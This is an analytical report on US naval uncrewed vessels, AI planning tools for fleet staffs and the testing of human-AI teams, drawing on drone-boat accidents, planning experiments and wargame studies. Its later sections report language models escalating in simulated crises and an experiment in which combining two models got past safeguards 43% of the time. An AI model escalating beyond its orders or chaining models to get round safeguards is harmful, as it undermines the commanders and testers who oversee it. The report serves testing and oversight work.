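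Clear handovers matter more as the fleet grows. The Navy ordered 30 medium uncrewed vessels in September 2026, according to *Navy Orders 30 Drone Ships* (Trevithick, 2026). If control of each vessel were handed over twice a day and one handover in 500 went wrong, the Navy would have a confused handover about every eight days.

### The *Theodore Roosevelt* deployment

On 14 October 2026, acting Navy secretary Hung Cao announced that the *Theodore Roosevelt* carrier strike group had deployed on 8 October with a medium-sized uncrewed surface vessel. It was the first carrier strike group to deploy with an uncrewed vessel too large to stow on a ship, according to The Maritime Executive's *Unmanned Vessel Deploys With Carrier Strike Group for the First Time* (2026).

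Vincent (2026) reports in *US Navy deploys unmanned maritime drone to support carrier strike group* that Navy spokespeople would not identify the vessel. It is almost certainly Seahawk, because in September Leidos named Seahawk as the group's vessel and the Navy released pictures of the destroyer USS *Chafee* practising refuelling with it. When Leidos delivered Seahawk in 2021, it was unarmed and had equipment for surveillance and tracking submarines. Cao said, "Imagine having more guns out there," but the Navy has not disclosed what the vessel now carries.

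The deployment should show how well a strike group can keep in touch with such a vessel. Bradley Martin, a retired Navy captain at the research organisation RAND, expected the Navy to test whether it works best near the other ships or over the horizon. The earth's curve limits a direct line-of-sight link to about 19 nautical miles if the antennas are 30 metres above the water on a warship and 10 metres on the vessel. Farther away, the vessel needs a satellite or an aircraft to relay its messages. Seahawk is also slower than the carrier. If the carrier left at 30 knots and the vessel followed at 20, the gap would grow by 60 nautical miles in six hours. Martin's comments and the information about Seahawk's speed come from Breaking Defense's *A Navy carrier is about to deploy with a robot ship*, published before the group left.

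The wider command structure was still unsettled then. Admiral Daryl Caudle, the head of the Navy, had described in February an "unmanned dilemma" over how to organise these vessels. One idea was a single commander for all uncrewed systems, but Martin preferred to leave them with the existing surface, submarine and aviation communities so that each learned to use them. In January, Breaking Defense (2026) had reported that Sea Hunter and Seahawk would move from experimental use to fleet control, and that the Navy planned three new divisions for uncrewed surface vessels. These arrangements cover who trains, equips and assigns the vessels, but a vessel at sea also needs instructions on whose orders to accept if its controlling ship sinks.

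Shephard's *Who commands the uncrewed systems when the mothership goes down?* raised that question in November 2026, and the Navy has not answered it in its public statements about the deployment. Another warship in the group could take over quickly if it were within range, but its crew might be fighting for their own ship. Staff at a centre ashore would work in calmer conditions, but they would depend on satellites and know less about the battle. An airborne controller could reach the vessel from a long distance, but only until the aircraft had to land.

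The group could settle the order of succession before sailing. For example, the nearest destroyer might be allowed to claim the vessel after 20 minutes of silence, and a shore centre after 40. Before claiming the vessel, either one should call the controlling ship on another circuit, because the ship may have lost only its link to the vessel. In that case the destroyer could relay its orders. If the destroyer takes over and the original ship later reappears, that ship should have to ask for control back, so that two crews don't direct the vessel at once.

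### The 2025 drone-boat accidents

Two accidents off California in the summer of 2025 involved much smaller boats. On 23 June, a support boat was towing an uncrewed boat out of Channel Islands Harbor when the uncrewed boat's engine started. The uncrewed boat accelerated past the support boat and capsized it, throwing the captain into the water. Rescuers recovered the captain, who declined medical attention. The Navy told DefenseScoop that the uncrewed boat had received "an inadvertent command", but did not answer when asked whether a person or a technical fault had caused it (*Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*).

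In July one drone boat stalled during another test. While officials tried to fix a software glitch, a second boat hit the stalled boat's starboard side, jumped over its deck and landed back in the water. Jeans of Reuters, who first reported the collision, wrote that one boat came from Saronic and the other from BlackSea Technologies. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) describes the stalled boat as adrift and the other as approaching at high speed.

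One unnamed source with direct knowledge told Jeans that both accidents involved software failures and human error. The source also said that communication had broken down between the boats' onboard systems and the external software that controlled them.

| Kind of fault | Capsizing, 23 June | Collision, July |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Reported by the unnamed source, without details | A glitch affected the stalled boat; why the other failed to avoid it is not public |
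| Operator error | Reported by the same source; the Navy has not said whether a person sent the command | Reported by the same source, who did not say what anyone did wrong |
| Communication | The boat received a command it should not have; the source blames a breakdown between programs | The source blames a breakdown between programs |

The communication fault was apparently between two programs, so neither accident is known to have involved a lost radio link. Both are still relevant to what a vessel should do when its link fails. The July collision shows that a stopped boat can endanger others, particularly if they do not know it has stopped.

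The capsizing shows the danger of relying on a software setting to keep an engine off. Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled*, a blog post copied from a longer account, appears to describe the same accident. In that account, the crew had put the engines in neutral and turned off autonomy, which they were not supposed to enable until the boats were well out to sea. A physical switch that disconnected the engine during towing would have blocked a mistaken command from either a person or a program.

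After the collision, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit indefinitely paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, which supplied some of the control software. L3Harris defended its product, and the Pentagon did not explain the pause, so the pause does not show that the company's software caused either accident. Before the two accidents, more than a dozen drone boats failed in a Navy exercise off California in May, and sailors warned of possible deaths, according to Loizos (2025), in *Anduril’s autonomous weapons stumble in tests and combat, WSJ reports*.

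The Navy has since used such boats in real operations. Vincent reports that in the summer of 2026 the Navy sent one of Saronic's Corsairs to rescue the pilot and gunner of a helicopter that had come down in the Strait of Hormuz.

### How many vessels one person can supervise

Research on remote operation does not give a single safe number of vessels for one operator to supervise. *What factors may influence decision-making* (2022), a systematic review of research relevant to uncrewed ships, cites a 2013 study which found that displays barely supported someone monitoring even one vehicle. Most studies in the review predate 2021, and many concern aircraft. Newer vessels can do more by themselves, and ships move more slowly than aircraft, which gives the operator longer to decide.

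Robotics researchers estimate the limit with a simple formula, and call the result "fan-out":

*Vessels per operator = (time a vessel can safely go unattended + attention it then needs) ÷ attention it then needs*

The times in this table are invented, but they show how quickly the number falls.

| Situation | Safe time unattended | Attention needed each time | Most vessels per operator |
|---|---|---|---|
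| Open ocean | 29 minutes | 1 minute | 30 |
| Coastal traffic | 8 minutes | 2 minutes | 5 |
| Coastal traffic, poor display | 8 minutes | 4 minutes | 3 |
| Warning an unknown vessel | None | Continuous | 1 |

Better navigation software lets a vessel go unattended for longer, but it does less to help an operator understand a problem quickly. According to the review, remote operators lack "ship sense", the knowledge that sailors get from feeling a ship move and looking outside. Sending them more sensor data to make up for this can overload them. The review also warns of the boredom that Patriot crews faced on long watches.

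Even these limits are too generous, since they assume the operator never rests and the vessels need help one at a time. In coastal traffic, each of the five vessels needs attention a fifth of the time. If those needs arise independently, at least two vessels will need attention at once about 26% of the time. With three vessels, the figure falls to about 10%.

When contact is lost, a commander cannot assume that vessels will need attention independently of one another. Panter notes that the failure of one satellite could affect a group of vessels. They might all stop reporting together, head for the same meeting point and need attention again when the link returned. A commander should therefore choose the number of vessels per operator with such a failure in mind, and keep a spare operator who can take over a vessel in trouble. The spare operator should follow the vessels' displays during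 the watch, because with a poor display it could take four minutes to understand what had happened.

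## Using AI to prepare options for fleet commanders

The staff of a maritime operations center, the headquarters from which a commander directs a fleet, usually have hours or days to decide, while an air-defence crew may have seconds. In *Accelerate Human-Machine Teaming in the Maritime Operations Center*, Posey describes these centers as the hubs where a numbered fleet brings together intelligence, operations and logistics. A fleet commander has time to read a plan and reject it, but can choose only among the options that the staff and their software present.

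### From data to orders

Suppose a fleet commander has five destroyers and three days to get eight tankers through a strait that an enemy may have mined. The commander wants a plan by evening. A neighbouring country has offered to let the tankers wait in its port for two days while minesweepers check the route, but the offer is in an email to a liaison officer.

| Step | What the software does | How it can narrow the choice |
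|---|---|---|
| Data selection | Searches intelligence reports, ship positions and fuel records | Misses the offer, because it does not search email |
| Assessment | Summarises the threat and states the problem | Turns "get the tankers through safely" into "escort the tankers now" |
| Generating options | Drafts 40 escort schemes | Varies the number of destroyers but never the date |
| Ranking | Scores the schemes and keeps three | Gives early arrival a high weight, so slower and safer schemes drop out |
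| Staff review | Answers questions and prepares the briefing | Directs attention to the details of three schemes |
| Orders | Turns the chosen scheme into tasks for each ship | May lose a condition, such as turning back if a ship finds a mine |

The first five steps come before the commander's decision. The commander then sees three options, all of which involve escorting the tankers immediately. Waiting in port might be better, but nobody has considered and rejected it. The last step can change the plan after the commander has approved it, which is the problem of translating intent into tasks.

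Suppose each of the first four steps has a 90% chance of keeping the best option, and the steps fail independently. The chance that all four steps keep it is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. The commander would miss the best option about one time in three, however carefully the staff checked the options that remained.

Better data would help with the first step. Vice Admiral Karl Thomas, the director of naval intelligence, said in January 2025 that AI in operations centers needs a "trusted and curated" source of data, according to Nextgov's *Navy ops centers need AI to sift through troves of intel data* (2025). But curating data also means leaving some of it out, and a liaison officer's email could easily be excluded.

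### What is in use and what is planned

US commands already use the Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence from many sources and helps staffs choose targets. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told Congress in his May 2026 *Written Statement for the Record* that Maven had more than 50,000 users. He said that Maven and a related data platform had enabled US forces to strike more than 13,000 targets in Operation Epic Fury, the campaign against Iran. Maven and Anthropic's language model Claude together suggested hundreds of targets and gave their precise locations, according to a Washington Post report cited in the Washington Examiner's *Understanding the Pentagon's push to become an 'AI-first fighting force'*.

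Stanley's figures for speed are hard to interpret. He said in one passage that Maven and the data platform cut targeting "from days into seconds", and in another that the time to synchronise targeting fell "from weeks to hours". He may have been describing different parts of the process. He gave no figures for how many suggestions were wrong or how often commanders rejected one, and neither can be worked out from the number of targets struck.

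The Pentagon launched Agent Network on 25 June 2026. Its software agents are supposed to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and give commanders options "within seconds", according to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. (The Trump administration has rebranded the Department of Defense as the Department of War.) Stanley's office leads the project with the US commands for the Pacific, Europe and Latin America, and the contractors include Lumbra and Palantir, which built Maven. MeriTalk lists operational planning among the intended uses, so the network could affect how fleets plan as well as how they choose targets.

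The department states that Agent Network does not select or strike targets by itself and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. This explains who approves an action but not how the agents choose which options to show. Most of the announcement describes what the network will do, including the testing it will undergo. The phrase "within seconds" is a promise about speed, and the announcement does not give an error rate or list any functions that commanders already use.

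A defence intelligence official outside the project told Defense One that tracking how every agent performs is a major challenge (*Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*). The official was enthusiastic about letting staff build their own agents but thought governing all of them would be nearly impossible.

The US Navy's Strategy to Weaponize Data and Artificial Intelligence, released on 14 July 2026, is a seven-page plan for the whole service. It centres on a five-stage "Bits2Effects Cycle": collect data, move it, classify it and control access, analyse it, then test and use the results. Each stage depends on the one before, so MeriTalk describes the cycle as a way to find bottlenecks.

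The strategy gives the Navy until 31 December 2026, the end of the first quarter of fiscal year 2027, to bring in at least five AI capabilities, turn its inventory of AI projects into an authoritative register, and set up an AI War Council. According to DefenseScoop's *SECNAV Hung Cao unveils plan for Navy* (2026), the council will set priorities and approve in advance how rules on data sharing, classification and AI use may change in wartime. The Navy also wants to double its number of qualified data and AI specialists by the end of fiscal year 2029.

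The strategy described in the Department of the Navy's *Acting Secretary of the Navy Signs Strategy to Weaponize Data* (2026) sets targets, and its language about out-learning and out-fighting "any adversary" is advocacy. One aim, pushing decisions about risk "to the lowest level", matters directly to fleet staffs. A staff could then adopt a useful tool quickly, but it may have less expertise to judge the tool than a central office.

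The planning tool Thunderforge is closer to the tanker example. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that the company Scale AI would develop it to help draft plans and wargame alternative courses of action.

### Experiments with planning staffs

The most detailed public comparisons come from the other services. In 2025 the US Air Force held a series of trials in Las Vegas called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* describes the second trial, in which teams with and without AI matched weapons and aircraft to targets. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* gives the Air Force's account of the third, in which American, Canadian and British operators tested software that plans longer sequences of actions, such as a bomber's route and the refuelling it needs.

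The US Army's Command and General Staff College ran two experiments with AI agents, both reported in Small Wars Journal. *AI-Enabled Wargaming at the U.S. Army Command and General Staff College* describes a November 2025 game in which 32 officers used an agent to work out the result of each turn. *Enhancing Mission Analysis* (2026) compares a staff of 14 students with two students who used agents for mission analysis, the step in which a staff defines the problem before proposing solutions.

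| Experiment | Time with AI | Time without AI | Quality and errors | Who judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second DASH trial | About 8 seconds for 10 options | About 16 minutes for 3 options | Some AI options were not viable | The Air Force |
| Third DASH trial | Under a minute | About 19 minutes | 97% of the best tool's options were viable, against 48% of people's | The Air Force |
| Army wargame | Nine turns in under three hours | Two turns at most | Plans comparable to an experienced headquarters'; the AI underestimated enemy missiles | Senior observers |
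| Army mission analysis | 2 hours | About 5 hours | 60% equivalent to the human briefing, or 90% without graphics; no risk assessment | No outside judge named |

The third DASH trial has the most striking result, but that result compares the best of several tools with typical human performance. "Viable" also describes each option separately, so ten viable options could all be versions of the same plan.

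In the second trial, the software could recommend an infrared-guided weapon without allowing for cloud, an error that a busy reviewer might miss. Breaking Defense pointed out that such subtle errors are harder to catch than absurd ones and take more expertise to correct. In the third trial, people added the effects of weather by hand because the simulation could not fully include them, so the 97% figure does not show that the tools had overcome this weakness.

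Software can also generate more options than an officer has time to review. According to the Pentagon's account of the second trial, two companies' software each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. An officer who spent ten seconds on each would need 50 minutes for a single problem, so the software has to rank them and the officer sees only a few. Before a possible adjustment, 70% of one algorithm's recommendations were valid, and at that rate 90 of the 300 would be invalid.

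In the Army's mission analysis experiment, the larger staff used about 70 person-hours and the pair with AI used 4. The AI wrote clearer problem and mission statements, but it left out the risk assessment because of gaps in its instructions. The scoring treated the human briefing as 100%, so the AI could not score higher by including something the students had missed. The agents ran on models about as capable as GPT-4.1, and newer models are more capable.

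In the wargame, the officers and the software agent corrected each other. On the sixth turn, the agent found a fuel shortage that the officers planning supplies had not noticed. The officers raised the enemy's lethality when the agent was too optimistic about losses. Without that correction, the extra turns would have repeated the same mistake. The nine turns were the total for two groups, so each group's gain may be smaller than the fivefold increase the article reports.

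*MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, on mission analysis. For each of ten invented crises, a model read ten to twelve documents and wrote a briefing of up to 3,000 words. Another language model graded the briefings against 1,257 requirements written by experts. The best model, Muse Spark 1.3, met 62% of the requirements.

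Across the main group of 16 models, the briefings met 58% of the requirements when one document stated the answer, 49% when the answer was spread over several facts, and 33% when the model had to infer it. They did worst at identifying what the commander would need to know before deciding, meeting 31% of those requirements. About six in ten failures were omissions. In one case, the documents named seven partner governments, but the briefing mentioned only "willing regional partners", which was accurate but too vague for the staff to plan from.

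Each briefing also contained about four of the listed mistakes, such as treating an unconfirmed report as fact. Giving the models more time to reason did not consistently help. GPT-6 Astra scored somewhat higher without the word limit, so the limit caused some of the omissions.

Four trained planners graded a sample of the same items, and the AI judge agreed with their majority 78% of the time. But no planner wrote a briefing, so nobody knows whether a human staff would score above or below 62%. Scale AI, which ran the benchmark with another company, has a commercial interest in military planning software.

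Omissions in a model's answer are most dangerous when the reader does not know the subject. Chapa and Cantu (2025) found in *Human-Machine Planning* that students at the Marine Corps staff college used a language model most during mission analysis and were more likely to consult it outside their own specialties. An artillery officer assigned to plan supplies has good reason to ask for help, but may not notice if the answer leaves out fuel.

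### Wargames with experts and language models

Other studies examine which actions a model chooses. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) presented 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, with a fictional crisis near the Taiwan Strait. A US carrier group faced many small Chinese militia vessels, and each team chose among 21 possible actions over two moves. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o then simulated similar teams in the same game.

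GPT-3.5 matched the experts on 16 of the 21 actions, meaning it chose them about as often as the experts did. GPT-4 matched them on 10 and GPT-4o on 9. But GPT-3.5 was more likely than the other two to fire at the Chinese vessels, so the number of matches does not show how a model handled the most important actions. All three models were more likely than the experts to favour holding fire unless fired upon, while GPT-4 and GPT-4o were more willing to let an AI weapon select targets.

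The simulated discussions were poor, showing what Lamparth and colleagues call "farcical harmony". The results did not change significantly even when the players were all supposed to be pacifists or aggressive sociopaths. A staff that uses one of these models to simulate a debate among officers may not get any real disagreement.

Newer models remain sensitive to how people describe a situation. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), GPT-5.2 and versions of Claude and Gemini played out nuclear crises. A deadline raised GPT-5.2's median peak escalation from 175 to 900 on the study's scale, while Claude's was around 850 with or without one. Models that were losing sometimes became less aggressive but never made even a symbolic concession. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, in a game about Greenland. All eight escalated more when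 the instructions emphasised coercion, and emphasising norms strongly reduced escalation.

These later games differ from Lamparth and colleagues' and did not compare models with human experts, so they cannot show whether newer models are more aggressive than older ones or than people. Playing a national leader in a nuclear crisis is also very different from drafting an escort plan. The models' sensitivity to wording is more relevant to a fleet staff. Earlier research reviewed in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) found that rewording a crisis prompt, or running the same prompt again, changed models' decisions. A deadline such as "by evening" in a fleet commander's request could change the kind of option the software recommends.

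A staff can easily check for this by asking the same question in several ways and with more than one model. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes a comparison in which Llama 3.1 8B escalated far more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If the top option changes with the wording or the model, the staff should tell the commander.

### A procedure for the staff

The staff in the tanker example could use five steps.

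1. Before anyone generates options, the commander states the aim and the criteria, with their weights. The staff also write their own description of the problem before reading the software's.
2. The staff include at least one option that differs in kind. Sending four destroyers instead of three does not count, but waiting in port or taking another route does. Someone should draft this option without the software, which may already have defined the problem too narrowly.
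3. The staff and software record what they rejected and why. The record can group similar options, for example "22 schemes rejected because they need more than five destroyers". If two more destroyers arrive, the staff will know which schemes to reopen.
4. An officer traces each key fact to its original source. A fact is key if the ranking would change without it. Three summaries may all describe the northern channel as free of mines because of the same unconfirmed report.
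5. An officer who did not prepare the top recommendation argues against it in front of the commander. A language model can suggest objections, but the officer has to decide which are serious and defend them.

The weights can decide which option wins. Suppose sailing immediately scores 9 for speed and 5 for safety, while waiting in port scores 5 and 8. If speed counts for 60% of the total, sailing immediately wins by 7.4 to 6.2. If safety counts for 60%, waiting wins by 6.8 to 6.6. Staff who set the weights after seeing the scores could justify either choice.

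Nobody has tested this procedure as a whole. Chapa and Cantu recommend something similar to part of it, in which planners compare their own analysis with the AI's at fixed points. They found that without such points, students tended to consult one another instead of using the software. These checkpoints might also reduce automation bias.

### Faster planning and the commander's choice

Faster planning gets orders out of headquarters earlier, which gives ships more time to prepare. An Army brigade that used AI to extract tasks and deadlines from its orders sent a warning order to its battalions within an hour, according to the Modern War Institute, although people still had to judge assumptions and risks. Faster planning also lets a staff examine more of what might go wrong. CSIS's *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations* adds that large, centralised staffs are vulnerable to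 attack and that smaller ones with AI can produce better options sooner.

The time saved depends on which task becomes faster. If a fleet plan takes 12 hours to prepare, generating options in 8 seconds instead of 16 minutes saves about 2% of that time. Cutting mission analysis from five hours to two saves 25%. The staff could spend two of the three hours saved on the procedure above and still issue orders an hour earlier.

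The main concern is that a commander may merely accept a machine's description of the problem. Commanders have always depended on human staffs to narrow the choice well, but officers who have argued over a plan can remember what they gave up and explain it when asked. Software may leave no record of the trade-offs unless somebody has required one. Critics cited in *Enhancing Mission Analysis* warn that a well-organised AI briefing can hide trade-offs that a human staff would have exposed through "friction and debate". If several headquarters use the same model, they may also all miss the same option.

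When staff have hours to plan, the evidence favours using AI to extract tasks, draft text and look for consequences, while the staff define the problem and write the option that takes a fundamentally different approach. If an attack leaves only ten minutes, they may have to skip the formal argument and the full record, but they should still check the facts that would change the choice and consider whether a different kind of response is possible.

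Using AI to cut the number of planning staff is riskier than using it to cut their hours. In the Army's experiment, two people with AI did much of the work of 14. If a navy cut its planning teams to two, the same people who instructed the software would also have to check where its facts came from, propose an alternative and argue against its recommendation.

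## Testing the crew and machine together

MA-Bench graded briefings that language models wrote by themselves, so its scores do not show what a staff would do with those briefings. Tests of air-defence software leave a similar gap if they measure only how often it labels contacts correctly, because the crew may catch its errors, miss them, or overrule it when it is right. Singh and Szajnfarber (2025), in *A New Test & Evaluation Regime for Human-AI Systems*, argue that testing has focused on the equipment's performance and reliability and neglected how operators work with it.

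### Why software tests are not enough

Adding a person to good software can make the result worse. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) gives an example in which an AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and the two together 69%. The AI made people more accurate, but the two together did worse than the AI alone because people were poor at deciding when to trust it. In that case, a navy that tested only the software would expect 73% accuracy from the crew and software together instead of 69%.

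The example illustrates a wider finding. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined the results of 106 experiments and found that, on average, people and AI together did significantly worse than the better of the two alone. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the losses came in decision tasks, while teams creating content gained, and that the experiments from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall effect. When people alone did better than AI alone, the team also tended to beat both. All the experiments date from 2020 to 2023, so they are weak evidence about crews using current models. But they show that testers cannot work out a team's accuracy from separate scores for the people and the software.

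People's beliefs about a teammate can also affect how well a team performs. In *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (2025), some teams had a teammate that appeared to be an AI but was secretly controlled by a human expert. These teams did worse than all-human teams, and the gap grew as the task became harder. Because a human was controlling the teammate, testing software alone could not have predicted this result.

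The US Department of Defense (DoD) accepts the need to test the whole team. Its guidebook for testing during development, *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), describes testing of human-machine teaming and calibrated trust as critical. Its manual for later operational tests (DoD, 2024) requires testers to evaluate whether users can predict what a system will do, and whether they can recognise and react to unexpected behaviour. However, the manual's December 2024 edition did not apply to generative AI or reinforcement learning because test procedures for them were not yet mature, so it left out the language-model agents that fleet staffs are beginning to use.

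### An assurance case for stopping a mistaken engagement

An assurance case is a set of claims about a system, the evidence for them, and the argument connecting the two. Suppose a navy wants to claim that "the watch team stops a mistaken engagement in time". No test could settle this as worded, because it does not specify which team, how much time or how often. Testers could narrow it to:

*When the combat system wrongly labels an aircraft hostile at 23 miles or more, a qualified watch team cancels the engagement before launch at least 95% of the time.*

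The claim covers one version of the software, aircraft flying at up to 6 miles a minute, and no more than 20 tracks. The 23-mile minimum comes from timing the team. Suppose that in the slowest preliminary trial, a team took 70 seconds to notice the error, 40 to agree to stop, and 20 to give the order and see it take effect. The aircraft would fly 13 miles in that total of 130 seconds. If the ship must launch by the time the aircraft is 10 miles away, as in the earlier examples, the wrong label has to appear when the aircraft is at least 23 miles away. A team that first saw the label at 16 miles would have only 60 of the 130 seconds it needed.

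| What the team must do | Evidence | Possible weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that the label is wrong | Time from the wrong label to the first person questioning it | The crew expected testers to plant an error |
| Agree to stop | Recordings of the voice circuits | The captain had fewer distractions than in a real fight |
| Get the order to the weapon | Timed tests of the stop control on a real ship | The simulator's controls respond faster than the ship's |
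| Still engage real attackers | Trials in which the aircraft is hostile | Too few of these trials to reveal a problem |

Testers need to test the whole sequence as well as each step. If noticing, agreeing and stopping each succeeded 98% of the time, independently, all three would succeed together only about 94% of the time, which is too low to support the claim.

The argument has to include reasons why simulator results should hold at sea. These might be that the trials used the same software and consoles as the ship, crews typical of those who will deploy, and a workload at least as heavy as in combat. If any of these is false, the evidence supports less than it seems to. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) warn in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* that claims and evidence without a sound argument create only the appearance of assurance.

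The case does not cover fast missiles, errors that first appear inside 23 miles, crews that have lost practice since the trials, or kinds of fault the testers never thought of. The navy should write these limits beside the claim, because a commander who sees only "95%" might rely on it in these situations.

### Designing the trials

DoD (2023), a summary of US test policy, calls for representative users and a realistic operating environment in cybersecurity tests. Tests of a watch team also need both. The crews should come from several ships and include people who have just joined and people near the end of a long watch. *Improving the State of the Art for Training Human-AI Teams* (2025) describes plans to survey participants about themselves and their team before and after trials. Surveys like these could help testers tell whether a good result came from the software or from an unusually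 close crew.

Testers can build the other conditions from real failures and from the convoy example:

- **Heavy workload.** The crew fights off small boats while the aircraft approaches, with normal traffic on every voice circuit.
- **A sensor fault.** Some friendly jets' IFF replies stop appearing, and no alarm sounds.
- **Misleading data.** A military code from an airfield becomes attached to an airliner.
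- **A shift change.** The wrong label appears just before a new watch takes over, so the incoming crew may accept it without checking.
- **Lost communications.** The ship loses contact with a neighbour that has identified the aircraft correctly.
- **A changed order.** Halfway through, headquarters announces that a coastguard ship the crew has been keeping away is now an escort.

Each of these six conditions can be present or absent, which gives 2⁶ = 64 combinations. Testers who cannot run them all can use combinatorial testing, which covers every pairing of two conditions in as few as six well-chosen trials. This works if failures come from one condition or from two acting together. But more than two problems coincided on *Gettysburg*, so some trials should include several at once. Richard and colleagues add that nobody has established that testing small combinations is enough for AI agents.

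Most watches should contain no planted error, because a crew that expects one will check more carefully than it would at sea. Some trials also need real attackers, or a crew could pass by cancelling every engagement. If testers compare how crews perform with and without the software, they should vary which condition comes first, as the TADMUS researchers did and the Intelligent Ship team did not.

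The trials also have to match the job that people will do. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, judge human oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. They distinguish three increasingly demanding ways to do this: taking over when the software fails, detecting its errors, and working with it so well that the team outperforms either the person or the software alone. A crew might take over smoothly when the software announces a failure, yet miss a wrong label that comes with no warning. The claim about mistaken engagements depends on the crew detecting errors, so handover trials alone would not support it.

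### What to measure

| Measure | How to record it | What could mislead testers |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong actions | Count mistaken shots, warnings and labels | The trial may have offered few chances to go wrong |
| Missed threats | Count attackers that the team engaged too late or not at all | Stopping every shot prevents wrong actions but lets attackers through |
| Time to notice a fault | Start when the first sign appears; stop when someone questions it | An average may leave out teams that never noticed |
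| Time to stop | Continue timing until the weapon can no longer fire | Someone may press the button before the order takes effect |
| Workload | Combine questionnaires with eye tracking | People may keep the work easy by neglecting some contacts |
| Agreement with intent | Compare the outcome with aims the commander wrote beforehand | The commander may reinterpret the aims after seeing the result |

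Testers should report the share of teams that notice a fault within the time available, because average detection time leaves out the teams that never notice it. If eight of ten teams notice a fault in 40 seconds and two never do, the average looks good at 40 seconds, even though 20% of the teams failed.

The DoD manual uses "workload" to mean how much work the system can handle, so testers need a separate measure of the strain on the crew. *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (2025) also lists mode error, or mode confusion, which testers can measure by pausing the simulator and asking each person which mode is active and who has control. Before the collision, the bridge crew of *John S. McCain* would have given conflicting answers to those questions.

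Agreement with the commander's intent is the hardest measure to score. The convoy patrol, for example, could achieve its written goal and still drive away an escort that the commander wanted. Before each trial, the commander should write down the purpose, the limits and the worst outcomes, and update this record whenever the orders change. Assessors can then score the outcome against the version in force at the time, without knowing whether the team used the software.

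### How many trials are enough

Suppose watch teams stop the mistaken engagement in all 60 trials. The observed failure rate is zero, but the true rate may be higher. If each trial has a probability *p* of failure and the trials are independent, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

*(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05*

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so:

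*p ≈ 3/n*

*Estimating the chances of something that hasn't happened yet* (Cook, 2010) explains this "rule of three". With 60 clean trials, the bound is 3/60, or 5%, which is just enough to support the claim. If teams really failed 5% of the time, they would still have about a 1 in 20 chance of completing 60 trials without a failure. A single failure in the 60 would raise the bound to about 8%, and the navy could no longer make the claim.

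The last column of the table assumes testers hide one error in each four-hour watch. It leaves out watches with no error, which would add to the time.

| Trials without a failure | 3/n | Exact bound | Hours of testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30% | 26% | 40 |
| 60 | 5% | 4.9% | 240 |
| 300 | 1% | 1% | 1,200 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 12,000 |

Running one scenario 60 times with one crew would save time, but the runs would not be independent. The crew would soon remember the answer, and even if it didn't, it would bring the same skills and blind spots to every run. Suppose one crew in five cannot recognise the error being tested. A crew chosen at random would have an 80% chance of being one that can, and such a crew might pass all 60 runs. If it did, the navy would conclude that failures were rare when a fifth of its crews would fail.

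Using several crews helps, but repeated runs by the same crew still count for less than separate trials. Statisticians estimate the effective number like this:

*Effective trials = total trials ÷ (1 + (runs per crew − 1) × correlation)*

The correlation measures how similar one crew's results are to each other, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. If 12 crews each do five runs and the correlation is 0.5, the 60 runs count as 60 ÷ (1 + 4 × 0.5) = 20 independent trials, which raises the upper bound from 5% to 15%. But if every run succeeds, the results contain no information about the correlation, so testers have to estimate it from something else, such as how long crews took to notice the error. The most cautious choice is to count each crew as a single trial.

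Repeating one scenario causes a similar problem. If crews succeed 60 times against a false IFF code, testers still learn little about how those crews would handle a failed data link. The software may also change between runs. An AI agent that remembers earlier trials is no longer quite the same system. Testers can clear its memory before each run, but the crew at sea will be using an agent with weeks of memory.

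### Why AI agents are harder to test

Richard and colleagues examined whether existing testing methods are adequate for AI agents, which pursue a goal over many steps and can use tools, retain memories and delegate work to other agents. From 26 documents, mainly American, British and NATO, they extracted 240 practices for testing AI-enabled or autonomous systems. They identified eight assumptions behind these practices and argue that all eight hold less well for agents.

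| Group | What existing tests assume | How an agent can weaken the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Specifiability | Testers can describe the system's behaviour, inputs and connections well enough to choose representative tests | An agent that maintains the tactical picture chooses which ships' sensors to consult |
| Stability | Repeated trials are comparable, old results stay valid until someone changes the system, and its objective stays fixed | The agent passes its own past inferences to the next watch, while the version number stays the same |
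| Composability | Tests of the parts are a good guide to the whole | A supply agent and a strike agent write sound plans that assume different ship positions |
| Supervisability | A person understands the system and has the awareness, authority and time to stop it | The agent proposes changes faster than an officer can read them |

Testing each part of a system separately may not be enough. In an experiment that Richard and colleagues cite, attackers got unsafe outputs 43% of the time by combining two models, each of which had complied less than 3% of the time when attacked alone. The experiment did not involve a command system, but a navy could apply its lesson by attacking the whole system during testing instead of one agent at a time.

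Richard and colleagues conclude that the public record does not support broad claims about how such a system will behave. They think navies and other forces could still support narrower claims as the methods mature:

- **A bounded mission.** The agent does one job under stated conditions, such as proposing convoy routes in a particular sea. Makers of automated cars already define the roads, weather and speeds for which they test, but an opponent at sea can create conditions that nobody listed.
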